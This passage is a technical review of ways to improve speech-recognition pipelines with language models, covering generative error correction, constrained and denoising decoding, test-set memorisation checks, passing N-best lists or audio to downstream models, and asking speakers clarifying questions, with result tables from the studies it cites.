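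Generative error correction uses a large language model to produce a transcript from the N-best list. In Yang, Gu and colleagues (2023), *Generative Speech Recognition Error Correction with Large Language Models and Task-Activating Prompting*, the prompt is a short conversation. The user first asks whether the model knows what speech recognition is, then what a language model does in it, and then asks for an invented example of rescoring a list of hypotheses. The user then gives a worked example from the target domain and the list to be corrected. The idea is that answering the earlier questions helps the model do the task.

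Yang and colleagues used ten hypotheses from a 760-million-parameter recogniser, on read *Wall Street Journal* articles (WSJ) and spoken questions about air travel (ATIS).

| | WSJ | ATIS |
|---|---|---|
| 1-best | 11.87% | 8.82% |
| OpenLLaMA 13B, task-activating prompt | 11.53% | 8.61% |
| InstructGPT, plain prompt | 9.97% | 7.15% |
| InstructGPT, task-activating prompt | 8.72% | 6.39% |
| OpenLLaMA 13B, fine-tuned | 2.11% | 1.69% |
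| Oracle | 9.78% | 6.43% |

InstructGPT with the longer prompt went below the oracle WER on both sets (only slightly on ATIS), so it must have written some transcripts that were not in the N-best list, although the paper describes the prompted runs as rescoring. Small models could not do this. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, raised WER above 27% on both sets.

The fine-tuned OpenLLaMA used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. Its results are surprisingly good for a corrector with no access to the audio, but they probably don't come only from learning the recogniser's typical errors. The training pairs came from the same newspaper and airline questions as the test, so the model could also learn stock phrases and the transcribers' spelling conventions. The experiment does not separate these effects.

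*HyPoradise* has a broader set of results and a collection of more than 334,000 five-best lists. Its fine-tuning experiments used Whisper-Large as the recogniser and trained a separate LLaMA-13B corrector with LoRA for each kind of speech. The last column shows the compositional oracle, which may recombine words from the whole list.

| Speech | 1-best | Corrected | Oracle | Compositional oracle |
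|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read newspaper (WSJ) | 4.5% | 2.2% | 4.1% | 1.2% |
| Airline questions (ATIS) | 8.3% | 1.9% | 5.2% | 1.1% |
| Noisy recordings (CHiME-4) | 11.1% | 6.6% | 9.1% | 2.8% |
| Accented English (Common Voice) | 14.8% | 11.0% | 11.4% | 7.9% |
| TED talks | 8.5% | 4.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| Telephone conversations (SwitchBoard) | 15.7% | 14.1% | 12.6% | 4.2% |

The corrector beat the ordinary oracle on the first four sets. It also beat it on a set of interviews, but the reported oracle WER there is higher than the 1-best WER, which should not be possible when the 1-best is in the list. The corrector did not beat the compositional oracle on any set. Recombining words from the list could therefore account for all of these averages, and the evidence that the models supply new words comes from individual cases such as "Sinopec".

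Without fine-tuning, the gains were smaller. GPT-3.5 was given lists from a different recogniser, WavLM, which had been trained on audiobooks and was tested on news, noisy speech and accented speech. Instructions alone reduced WER by at most 9% relative, and WER rose slightly for Singaporean speakers. With ten worked examples from the same kind of speech, the reduction was between 10% and 21%. LLaMA-13B gave no improvement until it was fine-tuned.

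*HyPoradise* also includes a small downstream test on the airline questions. A BERT-based classifier identified the speaker's intent correctly for 97.4% of corrected transcripts, compared with 97.9% of true ones. A few keywords are often enough to identify the intent of an airline question, so the result is weak evidence about harder uses.

### Limits on what a corrector may write

In unconstrained decoding, the corrector can write anything. It can produce "metformin", but also a synonym that sounds nothing like the recording or a sentence that stops halfway. GPT-3.5 returned only the first few words of some utterances. Ma and colleagues compared three ways to keep a corrector closer to the recogniser's output.

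N-best constrained decoding allows only sentences from the list. With T5, whose probabilities are available, the program scores each hypothesis as

(1 − λ) log P(ASR) + λ log P(corrector),

where P(corrector) is the probability that T5, having read the whole list, would write that hypothesis. With a commercial chat model, the prompt simply asks for the number of the best option. Closest-match decoding lets the model write freely and then returns the hypothesis that needs the fewest edits to match what it wrote. Lattice-constrained decoding permits any path through the recogniser's lattice.

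The first two turn the corrector back into a reranker, so the oracle WER applies again. In the pharmacy example, even if the corrector wrote the perfect sentence, closest-match decoding would replace it with the nearest hypothesis, the 1-best, which still contains "metforming" and "fight". A lattice might contain a path that combines "the" with "flight", but it would not contain one with "metformin" unless the recogniser had hypothesised that word.

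Whether the safety is worth the tradeoff depends on the corrector. These are word error rates on LibriSpeech's harder test set, where T5 received ten hypotheses and the GPT models received five.

| | T5 on Transducer | GPT-3.5 on Transducer | GPT-4 on Transducer | T5 on Whisper small.en |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-best | 6.90% | 6.90% | 6.90% | 7.37% |
| Unconstrained | 6.37% | 6.64% | 5.79% | 6.39% |
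| N-best constrained | 6.15% | 6.52% | 6.55% | 6.69% |
| Closest match | 6.24% | 6.29% | 5.98% | 6.52% |

On the Transducer's output, T5 and GPT-3.5 did better when constrained. T5 reached its lowest WER, 6.10%, with the lattice constraint. The recogniser's score in the formula explains part of this gain, but in the original *N-best T5* experiments the constraint helped even at λ = 1, where that score drops out. GPT-4 did best unconstrained, and by a much larger margin on two other test sets. From the Transducer's lists for TED talks, unconstrained GPT-4 reached 9.09%, below the five-best oracle of 10.71%, while picking from the list gave 11.91%. But on TED talks transcribed by Whisper small.en, where the 1-best WER was already at 3.89%, unconstrained GPT-4 raised it to 4.60%.

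### Denoising language models

Training pairs are scarce because each one needs a recording with a known transcript. Denoising language models get round the shortage with synthesised speech. A text-to-speech program reads out sentences from a large text collection, and the recogniser transcribes the audio. The model then trains on these transcripts, errors included, with the original sentences as the correct versions. Gu and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 and reported WERs of 1.5% and 3.3% on LibriSpeech's two test sets. Other groups were slow to check the results because the pipeline has many parts and its code was not released publicly.

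In December 2025, Koch, Zeyer and colleagues published an independent version with code in *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition*. The recogniser made too few errors on synthetic speech, getting only about 2% of words wrong, compared with up to 4.8% on real test recordings, so they degraded the audio and replaced some words at random to create more errors. A light mixture of these changes worked best, while a heavy one raised WER on the harder test set from 3.66% to 3.89%.

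The corrector has 466 million parameters. The table compares it with an ordinary language model of similar size trained on the same text. The comparison uses a recogniser trained partly on synthetic speech.

| | Easier set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser alone | 2.03% | 4.44% |
| Ordinary language model, rescoring the list | 1.80% | 3.84% |
| Ordinary language model, used during the search | 1.73% | 3.70% |
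| Denoising model, greedy | 2.32% | 4.57% |
| Denoising model, rescored with the recogniser (DSR) | 1.79% | 3.70% |
| Denoising model, summed over hypotheses (DLM-sum) | 1.72% | 3.53% |

Greedy decoding, which accepts whatever the corrector writes from the 1-best, produced worse transcripts than no correction. Invented text did much of the harm. In one run, just four sentences added 0.35 points to WER on the harder set. Denoising speech recognition (DSR) pools the corrector's candidates with the recogniser's own and scores them all with both models, so a rewritten sentence has to fit the audio as well as the language. Koch and colleagues found that DSR made about as many repairs as greedy decoding but introduced far fewer new errors.

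DLM-sum also uses the rest of the N-best list. For a possible transcript y, it computes

P(y) = Σ P(corrector writes y, given h) × P(h),

where the sum runs over the hypotheses h, and P(h) is the recogniser's probability for each, scaled so that they add up to one. If "metforming" and "metformed" both lead the corrector to "metformin", their contributions add up. The search then combines log P(y) with the recogniser's own score for y, so the audio has a say over the new word too. A prompted chat model has no such check.

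In a fair comparison with an ordinary language model, the benefit of rewriting is modest here. DLM-sum lowered WER on the harder set by 0.91 points, while the ordinary model lowered it by 0.74. The 0.17-point difference is larger than the 0.06 points by which results varied between training runs, but the two methods tied on the easier set. The denoising model also needed longer training to pull ahead, and it did worse than the ordinary model on speech from other domains. These WERs are somewhat higher than those Gu and colleagues reported. Koch and colleagues suspect that Gu and colleagues' system benefited from spelling words out letter by letter and from using a speech synthesiser trained on outside data.

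One variant gave the corrector the recogniser's five most probable tokens at each position, with their probabilities, instead of a single transcript. With greedy decoding, WER on the harder set fell from 4.60% to 3.91%, so much of the information the corrector had lacked was already available in the recogniser.

### Memorised text and the West Frisian test

LibriSpeech consists of public-domain audiobooks, and Common Voice takes much of its text from Wikipedia, so a large language model may have been trained on their test transcripts. In *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025) found a substantial part of both test sets in public collections of pretraining text. They also compared recognisers that used language models trained with and without those sentences. Error rates differed only slightly, though the model that had seen the sentences gave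 them much higher probabilities.

Ma and colleagues tested directly for memorization. They showed GPT-4 a test sentence beside a paraphrase and asked which came from the test set, with "neither" as a third option. It picked the real sentence 33% of the time for LibriSpeech and 22% for TED talks, but only 2% and 9% of the time for two collections with restricted access. These results cast doubt on one of their best examples, a LibriSpeech sentence about removing a stomach "without spilling its contents". All five hypotheses had "spinning", which GPT-4 corrected to "spilling" while GPT-3.5 and T5 kept the error. GPT-4 may have recalled the word from the book rather than inferred it from context.

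*Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (Hao, Amooie and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by testing on text that was never online. The study covers West Frisian, a language with about 400,000 speakers in the north of the Netherlands. Four native speakers were recorded reading 103 sentences from a storybook with no electronic edition and 100 that a native speaker wrote for the study, which produced 811 utterances, or 1.5 hours of speech. The study also used the public Common Voice test set, which has 3,171 utterances.

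The recogniser was XLS-R, a multilingual model with a billion parameters, further trained on 5.5 hours of Frisian. Each corrector received the recogniser's five best hypotheses. In the generation condition, the model was prompted to write a corrected sentence close in sound to the hypotheses, and the prompt included between zero and ten worked examples from Common Voice. In the selection condition, the same model had to return the number of the best hypothesis. Since the model and the list are the same in both conditions, comparing them isolates the effect of letting the model write its own sentence.

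| | Common Voice | Unpublished text |
|---|---|---|
| 1-best | 13.5% | 21.1% |
| Three-word language model, used during the search | 12.1% | 19.2% |
| Five-best oracle | 9.6% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.1, generation (best setting) | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, generation (best setting) | 13.8% | 20.8% |

On Common Voice, GPT-5.1 reached a WER of 12.1% when it could only select a transcript, no better than the small three-word model. When it could write its own, it reached 8.9% with three worked examples, and 13.8% on unpublished text with ten. Both of these error rates are below the five-best oracle. The relative reduction in WER was 34% on the public set and 35% on the unpublished one. If GPT-5.1 had been reproducing memorized sentences, the reduction on the unpublished set should have been clearly smaller.

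Correcting one Common Voice sentence, "der wiene mar sa'n tweintich minsken op de ynformaasjejûn" (there were only about twenty people at the information evening), involved both kinds of repair. The 1-best began "de wine mat" and split the last word in two. GPT-5.1 could take "wiene" from the third and fourth hypotheses. None of the five hypotheses had "der", "mar" or the joined compound, so the model had to supply those itself. In selection mode, it picked the 1-best.

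As that compound suggests, some of the gain comes from correcting spelling. A recogniser trained on 5.5 hours of Frisian will often write a word roughly as it sounds, and a model that knows the written language can correct the spelling without resolving any real ambiguity. Such errors may matter little to a downstream model. The unpublished set is also narrow, with about 200 different sentences, each read aloud by four men in a quiet laboratory. Even so, it provides the best evidence that a model can recover words missing from the N-best list without having memorised the test sentences.

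Qwen3-8B was much less successful. It made Common Voice transcripts slightly worse and improved the unpublished text by at most 0.3 points. Hao and colleagues then fine-tuned it on the recogniser's five-best lists for the Frisian training set, which brought its best Common Voice result to 13.4%. But the fine-tuned model had mostly learned to copy, and in the generation condition it left 97.3% of Common Voice sentences unchanged. GPT-5.1 improved 35.1% of the Common Voice sentences and 54.9% of those in the unpublished text, though it made 7.5% of the unpublished sentences worse.

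### Long transcripts

All of these correctors work on one utterance at a time. In a lecture or a meeting, the evidence for a word may be in another utterance. For example, the recogniser may garble a name in the second minute and get it right in the twentieth. One remedy is to give a language model the full transcript and ask for a clean copy, but over thousands of words the model may skip passages or start to paraphrase.

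Chain of Correction, which Tang and colleagues proposed in 2025, first gives the model the whole uncorrected transcript as background. The model then corrects one segment per conversational turn, with its earlier corrections still in view. Each answer is short enough to compare with its source, and the model can still draw on the full text. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to do this on Chinese transcripts, including correcting punctuation and number formatting, and it outperformed their baseline systems. They had to choose a threshold for accepting changes, because a strict one left errors in place and a loose one allowed needless rephrasing.

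A corrector that works from the full text can also introduce errors. If the recogniser gets a name wrong in the same way almost everywhere, the corrector may treat the repeated error as the correct form and change the one place where the name was right.

### Which gains need training on the recogniser's own errors

For small correctors, nearly all the training errors need to come from a real recogniser. Dutta and colleagues found that BART improved only about a quarter as much when trained on invented errors as when trained on errors made by an early version of the same recogniser. Koch and colleagues likewise found that training pairs made by passing synthetic speech through the recogniser were clearly better than pairs made by masking or swapping words.

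A small corrector may increase errors when the recogniser changes. When Ma and colleagues applied the T5 model trained on Whisper's errors to the Transducer's output, WER rose from 2.79% to 3.86% on LibriSpeech's easier test set and from 6.90% to 7.72% on the harder one. Restricting T5 to the N-best list instead lowered WER slightly, to 2.62% and 6.65%. A change of subject matter had a similar effect. On TED talks transcribed by Whisper, the same model raised WER from 3.89% to 4.56% when unconstrained and lowered it to 3.64% when restricted. The denoising models transferred better between recognisers. Koch and colleagues' corrector still beat an ordinary language model on the output of a recogniser it had not trained with, perhaps because its decoding always uses the recogniser's scores.

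The largest language models can correct transcripts without such training. InstructGPT, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 each beat the oracle WER on at least one test set with only a prompt and, in some cases, a few examples, but the recognisers were weak or working outside their domain. For a strong recogniser such as Whisper large-v2, where prompting GPT-4 gained 1.4%, training on the recogniser's actual errors may be the only way to get much from correction. *HyPoradise* shows large gains from doing this with Whisper-Large. To collect the training pairs, engineers can send a commercial service synthetic speech or recordings they already have transcripts for, and save the transcripts it returns. They would need to recheck the corrector whenever the provider updates the service.

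## The case for giving the downstream model the alternatives

Reranking and error correction both settle on one transcript before the downstream model has checked the caller's account, searched the documents or compared the request with what the speaker said earlier. Another approach is to pass the alternatives to the downstream model, which can then use the context of the task to choose between "fifteen" and "fifty", or find that the difference doesn't matter.

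### Summing over the hypotheses

In terms of probability, the true wording is unknown, and the system should average over the possibilities instead of betting on one:

P(answer | audio) = Σ P(answer | h) × P(h | audio).

The sum has the same form as in DLM-sum, but P(answer | h) is the probability that the downstream model, not a corrector, gives to an answer when h is the transcript. This is called marginalising over the hypotheses. A plain cascade keeps only the term for the 1-best hypothesis. The formula assumes that the list covers the plausible transcripts and that the answer depends only on the words, not on tone of voice.

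Suppose a caller tells a bank's voice agent "please freeze my card", but the recogniser scores "please read my card" slightly higher. The figures are illustrative, and in every row the agent's other actions each have a small share of the remaining probability.

| Hypothesis | P(h given audio) | Show card details | Freeze card |
|---|---|---|---|
| please read my card | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| please freeze my card | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
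| Weighted sum | | 0.20 | 0.46 |

Given only the 1-best, "Please read my card", the agent would show the card details. Summing over the transcripts favours freezing the card by more than two to one, because the less likely transcript, "Please freeze my card", fits that action almost perfectly. "Please read my card" is a vague request to a bank, and no action fits it well. It is fluent, though, so a reranker trained only on ordinary English has little basis for ranking "freeze" higher.

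Running the downstream model on each hypothesis separately and adding up the results gives the wrong amount in the dollar example. The recogniser scores in the reranking example work out at 0.52 for "fifty" and 0.48 for "fifteen". The model would carry out either instruction with near certainty, so the sum reproduces those probabilities and "fifty" wins. If the payment app shows that Anna asked for fifteen dollars that morning, and this makes "fifteen" ten times as likely as "fifty", multiplying 0.48 by ten and rescaling gives "fifteen" a probability of 0.90. To make that adjustment, the model has to read both hypotheses alongside Anna's request.

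### When the highest score beats the sum

Running the downstream model separately on each hypothesis is still the simplest way to use an N-best list, because the model needs no changes. This multiplies the model's computation by the number of hypotheses. A system that answers from documents can likewise search once per hypothesis.

The tenth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC10), a research competition, provided a direct test using spoken conversations about hotels, restaurants and sights in San Francisco, with an N-best list for each of the tourist's turns. One task was to detect whether a turn required a look-up in a collection of frequently asked questions, as a question about parking fees would, or could be handled by the ordinary booking system. Thulke, Daheim and colleagues (2023), in *Task-oriented Document-Grounded Dialog Systems by HLTPR@RWTH for DSTC9 and DSTC10*, ran a detector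 based on RoBERTa-large on every hypothesis, then combined the scores by either using the weighted sum above or taking the highest score. The figures are F1 scores for detection.

| | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1-best | 93.5 | 86.0 |
| Probability-weighted sum | 94.5 | 86.5 |
| Highest score | 94.7 | 87.7 |

Thulke and colleagues call the weighted sum "mathematically more sound", but it gained 0.5 points on the test set, while using the highest score gained 1.7. The most likely explanation is that such detectors erred mainly by missing requests for information. The organisers' own paper, *How Robust R U?* by Kim, Liu and colleagues (2021), reports that a GPT-2 detector trained on written dialogues had 98.5% precision and 63.5% recall on the spoken validation set. Nearly every turn it flagged was a real request, but it missed more than a third of the requests. Accepting a turn if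 any hypothesis tested positive improved the detector's results.

Suppose three hypotheses have posteriors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the detector scores them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The weighted sum is 0.37, which falls below a cut-off of 0.5, while the highest score is well above it. Recognition errors probably destroy the words that mark a question more often than they create them, so one high score is better evidence than two low ones. A lower cut-off for the weighted sum might have brought much of the same gain as using the highest score.

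The weights may also have been poor. The sum is correct only if both of its probabilities are correct. The organisers used wav2vec 2.0, whose overconfidence made minimum Bayes risk decoding fail in Jinnai's experiments. The same overconfidence could push the sum towards the 1-best result. Taking the highest score instead does not use the weights.

That rule would be reckless for a bank transfer, where a single wrong hypothesis could move money. It also did no better than the other rule on the competition's next task, choosing the right document. Both rules raised accuracy on the test set from 77.0% to 77.7%, but both lowered it on the small validation set, where taking the highest score lowered it more. The lists also left little room for improvement, as Kim and colleagues report a 1-best WER of 24.09% and a ten-best oracle WER of 21.89%. When they pooled the values found in each hypothesis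 to track what the tourist wanted (the area, the price range and so on), the improvement was not significant. Their tracker was trained on written conversations about Cambridge and did badly on the San Francisco recordings even with true transcripts.

### Training a model on whole lists

A model given all the hypotheses at once can combine parts of them. *Improving Spoken Language Understanding by Exploiting ASR N-best Hypotheses* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a request that annotators transcribed as "harry porter". The recogniser's top three hypotheses were "how porter", "how patter" and "harry power". None of these is correct, but "harry" from the third and "porter" from the first together match the annotators' transcription.

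Li and colleagues at Amazon worked with about 8.7 million requests to the company's voice assistant, assigning each to one of 23 domains, such as shopping or music, using up to five hypotheses. They built classifiers around a small recurrent network and tried two ways of giving it the hypotheses. One joined them into a single text with separators. The other used the network to turn each hypothesis into a vector and averaged the vectors, repeating the top hypothesis when the list was short. The paper gives only relative reductions in error, but dividing each by the reduction from using the true transcript gives the recovered share.

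| Input at test time | Reduction in errors | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over separate predictions | 1.64% | 6% |
| Most confident of the separate predictions | 1.85% | 7% |
| Hypothesis closest to the true transcript | 3.71% | 14% |
| All hypotheses, joined as text | 11.67% | 43% |
| All hypotheses, averaged as vectors | 14.29% | 53% |
| True transcript | 27.04% | 100% |

The 14% is what a perfect reranker would have achieved with the same classifier that read the 1-best, and it still left most of the loss in place. On the 19% of requests where the 1-best contained an error, taking the most confident prediction cut errors by 9.95%, while using the hypothesis closest to the truth cut them by 7.25%, so the transcript with the fewest wrong words was not always the most useful. But on requests the recogniser had got right, taking the most confident prediction raised errors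 by 8.27%, which is why its overall gain was so small.

The 53% for averaged lists is harder to interpret because the classifiers were trained on different data. The one behind the 1-best and oracle figures was trained only on true transcripts, while those given lists were trained on the recogniser's output. Some of their advantage may therefore come from having learned its typical mistakes. They improved slightly even where the 1-best was perfect and there were no words to correct, with 4.50% fewer errors for joined text. The paper doesn't test a classifier trained on 1-best transcripts, which would have separated the effect of the training data from that of the extra hypotheses. However, the averaging classifier's gain grew as it received more hypotheses at test time, levelling off after four, so the extra hypotheses did account for some of the improvement.

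The same gap in the evidence affects the best-known result on DSTC2, an earlier competition in which systems had to turn telephone-style restaurant requests into labels such as "inform, price range, moderate". In *N-Best ASR Transformer*, Ganesan, Bamdev and colleagues (2021) joined up to ten hypotheses with separators, put the dialogue system's previous question in front, and trained BERT to produce the labels. Their model reached an F1 of 87.8 on 9,890 test utterances. The best system in their comparison that used only the top hypothesis scored 86.9, but it was a different, older model. Without the previous question, BERT's F1 was 86.5, so the 0.9-point lead could easily come from the context or from BERT itself.

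Ganesan and colleagues show that a plain list can replace a more elaborate format. A BERT system that took confusion networks as input, and used their word probabilities in its attention mechanism, scored 87.9 in F1 and 81.1% in utterance accuracy. The joined list scored 87.8 and 81.8%. With only 5% of the training data, the list scored 83.9 in F1, compared with 78.5 for the confusion networks. Ganesan and colleagues attribute this to BERT's pretraining on ordinary text, which a list of sentences resembles more closely. A list is also easier to get from a commercial recogniser than a confusion network.

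### Putting the alternatives in a prompt

Large language models can take the alternatives directly in the prompt, without the special architecture. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Exploiting ASR Uncertainty*, Dighe, Su and colleagues (2023) did this at Apple with Vicuna-7B and an in-house recogniser. They put each hypothesis on its own line, followed by its cost in brackets, and explained in the prompt that a low cost meant more confidence. The main task was to decide whether someone was talking to the device or to another person. The test set had 12,771 utterances addressed to the device and 2,274 addressed to another person.

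| Input to Vicuna-7B | Device speech accepted | Human conversation wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1-best, prompt only | 91.5% | 30.0% |
| 8-best with costs, prompt only | 85.9% | 43.0% |
| 1-best, fine-tuned | 90.5% | 8.3% |
| 8-best with costs, fine-tuned | 91.8% | 4.7% |

Without fine-tuning, the model did worse on both figures when given the list. In one example it called the first hypothesis the most likely because it came first, then took its cost as a sign that the recogniser had low confidence in it. After fine-tuning with LoRA, the list cut false acceptances by more than 40%. This comparison is fairer than the one on Amazon's data because the 1-best model had the same kind of training. Removing the costs after fine-tuning made little difference (4.9% instead of 4.7%). Replacing the instructions with gibberish also made little difference, so the model had learned to use the list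 from the training examples rather than from the instructions.

People talking to each other probably produce messier lists of hypotheses than people giving commands, so the messiness itself may help the model tell the two apart, with little need to repair words. A second task, recognising ten one-word commands in Google's Speech Commands recordings, depends directly on the word. Accuracy was 94.5% using the recogniser's top word unchanged, 97.0% with a fine-tuned model reading the 1-best, and 97.5% with eight hypotheses. In one case the correct command, "up", was last in a list of eight that began with "out" and "app". Most of the improvement, though, came from learning the recogniser's recurring errors, such as writing "Lyft" for "left".

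Dighe and colleagues chose lists partly because a full lattice written out as text would often have exceeded Vicuna's limit of 2,048 tokens. Confusion networks are more compact. In *Towards ASR Robust Spoken Language Understanding Through In-Context Learning*, Everson, Gu and colleagues (2024) wrote the competing words side by side with a separator, as in "how many towel|two|total|tow|tall yards did denver game|gain". They then dropped every word with a posterior below 0.3, which left "how many total yards did denver game|gain". Such a prompt shows which words are uncertain and what else the speaker may have said. The warning prompt in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) states only that the question may contain errors, without giving alternatives.

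Everson and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 written passages and asked it 4,800 questions about them. The questions were synthesised as speech and transcribed by a recogniser with a WER of 19.35%. They also tested intent classification on 809 airline requests. Scores are percentages, and an exact match means the answer matches the expected one word for word.

| Input to GPT-3.5 | Exact match, no example | Exact match, one example | F1, one example | Airline intent |
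|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-best | 36.5 | 43.0 | 70.2 | 84.6 |
| Filtered confusion network | 35.3 | 44.7 | 70.5 | 85.0 |
| Oracle hypothesis | not reported | 45.1 | 72.4 | 86.0 |
| True transcript | 42.5 | 47.9 | 76.2 | 88.1 |

With one worked example in the prompt, the network recovered 35% of the loss in exact matches, close to what a perfect reranker would have recovered. It recovered only 5% of the loss in F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers. The gain on airline requests was about three requests. With no worked example, the network did worse than the 1-best. On questions, the smaller BLOOMZ-3B did worse with the network than with the 1-best even when given an example.

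The format helped with some questions and hurt with others. For one question, the 1-best began "one was his article published", but the network listed "when" as an alternative to "one", and GPT-3.5 gave the right date. For another, the 1-best correctly read "what do these teachers not do", but the filtered network read "what do these teachers knocked knock to due", and the answer was "knock". Everson and colleagues also deleted the null entries, so the format cannot show that a word might not have been there at all. When more than about 70% of the words were wrong, the 1-best was the better input.

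Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5 are several generations behind the models of late 2026, which may handle a marked-up transcript much better without training. More recent evidence on this is only indirect. *Better Pseudo-labeling with Multi-ASR Fusion and Error Correction by SpeechLLM* (2025) gave Llama 3.2 1B confusion networks built from three recognisers' transcripts, and describes fine-tuning as necessary for the model to use them. But that model is very small, and it was used to correct transcripts rather than act on them.

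*When End-to-End is Overkill* (2025) measured how much a downstream translator could gain from the recogniser's alternatives. Translating the top candidate gave a BLEU score of 32.9, and always keeping whichever of the top five candidates translated best gave 36.0. The second score is an oracle figure and overstates the gain, because the best of five scores would be somewhat higher even if the candidates differed only by chance.

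*Ask, Don't Guess* provides the clearest sign that a current model may leave much of an N-best list unused. In a transcription test on meetings recorded with distant microphones, Gemini 3.8 Flash received five distinct hypotheses per utterance and ten worked examples. It removed 6% of the word errors, while choosing the best hypothesis each time would have removed 28%. A downstream model with a definite task and a conversation to draw on has more information than a corrector, but it works from the same list.

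### Asking the speaker

When neither the list nor the context settles what the user meant, the system can ask. In the bank example, freezing the card had the highest total, but at 0.46 it was too uncertain to act on without confirmation. Keeping the alternatives lets the system detect this uncertainty, which a corrected transcript would hide, and seek more evidence.

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive for Uncertainty*, built a system that finds doubtful words and chooses a question to suit the cause. The recogniser is Parakeet-tdt-0.6b-v2, which they left unchanged. Small networks of about ten million parameters each read its internal states and look for three kinds of failure:

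- In a perception error, noise or a bad connection has damaged the sound.
- In a comprehension error, the sound is clear but the word or accent is unfamiliar to the recogniser.
- In a deletion, the recogniser has skipped speech altogether, so there is no word whose confidence could be low.

The detectors mark the suspect places in the transcript, and GPT-5.2 writes a question for the speaker, such as a request to repeat a phrase somewhere quieter or to spell a name. The recogniser transcribes the reply, the detectors check it, and the exchange can run for up to three rounds. GPT-5.2 is allowed to change only the marked words.

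The detectors find many errors that the recogniser's confidence scores miss. On clean recordings of financial calls, they caught 58% of the wrong words, while a confidence measure based on entropy (how evenly the recogniser spreads its probability over the possible tokens) caught 24%. Both wrongly flagged about 4% of the correct words.

Peng and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 correct the same recogniser's N-best lists in a single pass, without asking anyone. The table gives WERs.

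| Speech | Recogniser alone | N-best correction | Three rounds of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read newspaper sentences | 4.23% | 3.78% | 3.77% |
| Indian-accented English | 6.08% | 5.84% | 4.72% |
| Financial calls with added noise | 17.57% | 17.08% | 12.12% |

On clean read speech, asking the speaker questions did no better than correction, so it would only have wasted the speaker's time. Under noise, correction removed about 3% of the errors and questions removed 31%. Peng and colleagues say this is because the right words were missing from the N-best lists, so only new speech could supply them.

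They also measured the effect on answers, using 200 spoken instructions from the OpenHermes and Alpaca collections. GPT-5.2 graded the answers out of 100. The average was 85.6 with the true text, 72.2 with transcripts of distorted speech and 82.6 after clarification, so clarification recovered 78% of the lost score, give or take 15 points. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, it recovered 85%. This is a much larger recovery than any of the prompting studies achieved, but clarification uses extra speech that those methods don't receive.

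GPT-5.2 played the user in place of a real person. It knew what the speaker had meant to say, and a speech synthesiser read its replies in a clear voice. When the synthesiser imitated the original Indian-accented speakers instead, WER ended at 5.15% rather than 4.72%, so about a third of the gain had come from the easier voice. Making the simulated user vague or impatient did not lower the answer scores, though that test used text replies instead of speech. Some replies failed even in the simulation. In one, the user spelled out "D-U-N-Z-O" and the system wrote "Zoe". A real caller on a noisy street may also have to repeat the words over the same noise.

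Detection limits how much correction is possible, because utterances with errors that no detector flagged never led to a question and passed through essentially unchanged. Misdiagnosing the cause of an error mattered less than missing the error. On the noisy calls, misdiagnosed utterances still improved about 60% as much as correctly diagnosed ones.

Questions also take the speaker's time and patience. *Ask, Don't Guess* tries to measure this burden as the number of interruptions per minute plus 0.05 for every repeated word. Its system, PARDON, monitors a live transcript, quotes the words on either side of a doubtful stretch, and asks what came between them. It learned where to ask by comparing transcripts that the recogniser, NVIDIA's Nemotron Speech Streaming, produced from a distant microphone and from a close one. It therefore looks for errors that clearer speech would fix and ignores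 confusions such as homophones, which would recur if the speaker repeated the words.

On the meeting recordings, where the recogniser's WER was about 30%, PARDON removed 23% of the errors with synthesised replies and 16% with replies from the close microphone. Both figures are for a burden of about six per minute, or roughly five interruptions for every minute of speech, which few people would put up with in a meeting. To beat Gemini's 6% from N-best correction, PARDON needed a burden of around two per minute.

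Many of those interruptions may be unnecessary for a system with a task to do. The sum over hypotheses suggests a stricter test, asking only when plausible transcripts lead to different actions. The system would not need to ask about "Send the report two Anna", but it would ask a short question to tell "fifty" from "fifteen". Neither system does this. Peng and colleagues' detectors flag words without regard to the task, and PARDON weighs the burden of interrupting against the expected number of word errors, counting an error in "two" the same as one in "fifty".

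## The case for giving the downstream model the audio

Asking the speaker a question brings in new evidence, but the system may not have fully used the recording it already has. In the dollar example, the recording contains the end of the word, where "fifteen" has an "n" and "fifty" doesn't. If the recogniser writes "fifty" and passes on only that text, later stages have no access to the sound. A speech LLM, a language model that takes audio directly as input, can still use it.

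Information theory gives this argument a formal version. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Let Y be the right action, A the audio, T the recogniser's transcript and T′ the transcript after a text-only correction. The recogniser computes T from A, and the corrector computes T′ from T, so

I(A; Y) ≥ I(T; Y) ≥ I(T′; Y).

Neither speech recognition nor text-only correction can add information about what the speaker wanted. When a corrector turns "metforming" into "metformin", it combines its knowledge of drug names with a clue in the text, and a capable downstream model could do the same. If the recognizer writes "fifty" when the speaker said "fifteen", the word contains no such clue. An N-best list preserves more information than a single transcript, but it can't contain more than the audio. Only a corrector that also receives the audio can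 recover information missing from the recognizer's output.

A transcript also leaves out tone of voice and background sounds. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) points out that a cascade drops this information before it makes any decision. Tags in the transcript can preserve some of it. In *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026), a cascade given only the words showed no measurable response to vocal cues, while one whose transcripts included tags for emotions and sounds showed a small response.

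The inequality describes what information is available, but a model may fail to use it. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of varied audio, so it may recognize more words in a noisy recording than a speech LLM's audio encoder. Adapting a language model to speech can also weaken its other abilities. *DirectSpeech2LLM* (2026), which proposes a speech LLM, treats a cascade as the upper bound for following instructions on unfamiliar tasks. Two studies from 2026 compared the arrangements directly and reached opposite conclusions.

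### Korean questions in noise

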